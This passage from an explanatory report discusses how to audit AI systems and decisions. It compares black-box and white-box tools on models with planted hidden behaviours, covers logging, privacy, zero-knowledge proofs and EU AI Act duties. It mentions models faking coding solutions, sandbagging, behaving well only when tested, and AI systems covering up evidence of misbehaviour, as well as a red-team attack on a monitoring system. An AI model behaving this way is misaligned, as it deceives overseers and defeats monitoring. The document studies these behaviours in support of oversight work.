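One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits. It did so in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often interpret, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with that model, but when the agent had it write users'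 messages, it invented users from Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. For a model that faked coding solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. The honesty vector was worse than useless because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

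These results seem to contradict *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), which argues that auditors who can only query a model may get unreliable results. Auditors who have the weights can mount stronger attacks, study the activations and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also recommends giving auditors documents, code and data from the model's development so that they can aim their tests better.

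But AuditBench is a limited test of that argument. All its models have a behaviour that the right prompt can trigger, which may not be true of a model that is sandbagging. The researchers planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training, and caution that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves. A more capable auditor might also make better use of white-box tools. Most importantly for reconstructing a reasoning path, the agent had to find out what a model tends to do, not why it gave a particular answer in a past run, and more prompting can't replace the activations for explaining that.

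*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the value of white-box tools varies. An auditing agent looked for biases that the researchers had planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box methods helped to find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Black-box audits succeeded more often with models that mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). White-box access is therefore probably most needed for biases that a model doesn't mention.

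### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Process evidence takes a lot of work to use even when it is cheap to store, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their white-box tools in several stages before their agent could use it, because the raw output was too long and noisy.

Detailed logs also put users' privacy at risk, since an agent's log may include their browsing history, private messages and purchases. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack chains of thought, partly because reporting is voluntary and the material may be sensitive. Saving activations instead of text gives little protection, since the text can often be recovered from them. As a compromise, companies could keep the detailed records, release them only to investigators who request them, and publish a shorter report.

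Companies also have secrets to protect. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

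Giving an auditor wider access doesn't give the public more to check. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A log can also give false assurance if it is unfaithful or an agent has tampered with it. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. The same month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a log still has to ask who or what could have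 changed it.

### Proving that a rule was followed without revealing it

Some claims about process can be checked without disclosing the process. Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to do this for automated decisions in 2017, in *Accountable Algorithms*. Applied to the lender, it has three steps:

1. Before making any decisions, the lender publishes a commitment to its rule. This is a short code, computed from the rule and a secret random number, that doesn't reveal the rule but would no longer match if the lender changed it.
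2. With each decision, the lender provides a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that the committed rule gives this decision for this applicant, and it reveals nothing else about the rule.
3. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof against the published commitment.

The lender can then show that it applied the same rule to everyone and didn't invent a new one to justify a rejection. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. The proof doesn't show that the rule is fair, and Model B would pass as easily as Model A. To rule out that the rule uses an address, the lender would also have to prove something about the rule itself, for example, that changing the address never changes the decision.

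Fingerprints and hashes serve a similar purpose for language models by helping auditors verify a replay, although in this case the verifier needs the model's weights. They too can show which computation took place, but not whether it was a good way to decide.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main logging duties on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include systems that assess people's credit, so the Act could cover either of the loan models. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit model.

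*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The Article sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

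For other systems, the Act does not specify exactly what to record, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* points out. The European Commission must issue guidelines on this part of the Act, which could make the duty more specific.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and the Act's original text sets a minimum of six months. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. Six months may be too short for an investigation if harm comes to light later, as it could with a biased lending model.

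These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

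Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

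artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged. However, the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk for credit assessment were among those postponed to December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that it doesn't owe an explanation under Article 86 until then.

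None of these Articles explicitly requires anyone to save activations or other internal states. Nor do they require all the information an auditor would need for an exact replay, such as batch sizes and the sampling seed. The Omnibus lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents and information through the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act. But this power covers material created or maintained under the Act, so these bodies can't use it to obtain activations that nobody saved.

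An explanation under Article 86 may not need internal states either. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For that purpose, it may be enough to tell a rejected applicant that a different address would have led to approval. A lender can establish this by running the same model on the application with the address changed. If the lender instead asks a language model to explain the rejection, the answer may be a confabulation, which the applicant could not easily detect.

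### The least evidence for each question

The table assumes that the records are genuine and that the auditor can identify the version of the model that produced the result.

| Audit question | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Is this proof, factorisation or sum correct? | The result and an independent way to check it |
| Do error rates differ between groups? | Decisions and their later outcomes for a representative sample of each group |
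| Would a different address have changed this decision? | The original application and the ability to run the same model on edited versions |
| Did the lender apply the same rule to everyone? | A commitment made in advance and a proof for each decision |
| Does the model have a hidden habit that prompts can trigger? | Extensive query access, preferably with control over how the model's text begins |
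| What did an agent do, and in what order? | Tool calls, tool responses and timestamps |
| Why did an agent do it? | The full transcript for possible reasons, and the ability to rerun the model with each reason changed |
| Did the model behave well only because it recognised a test? | The weights, and interventions on the activations that represent this recognition |
| Which intermediate values led to this answer? | The weights and all the tokens for a replay, followed by patching |
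| Did training cause the behaviour? | Training data and records, and ideally a model retrained without the suspected data |
| Was the developer negligent? | Test results, warnings, internal documents and interviews with staff |
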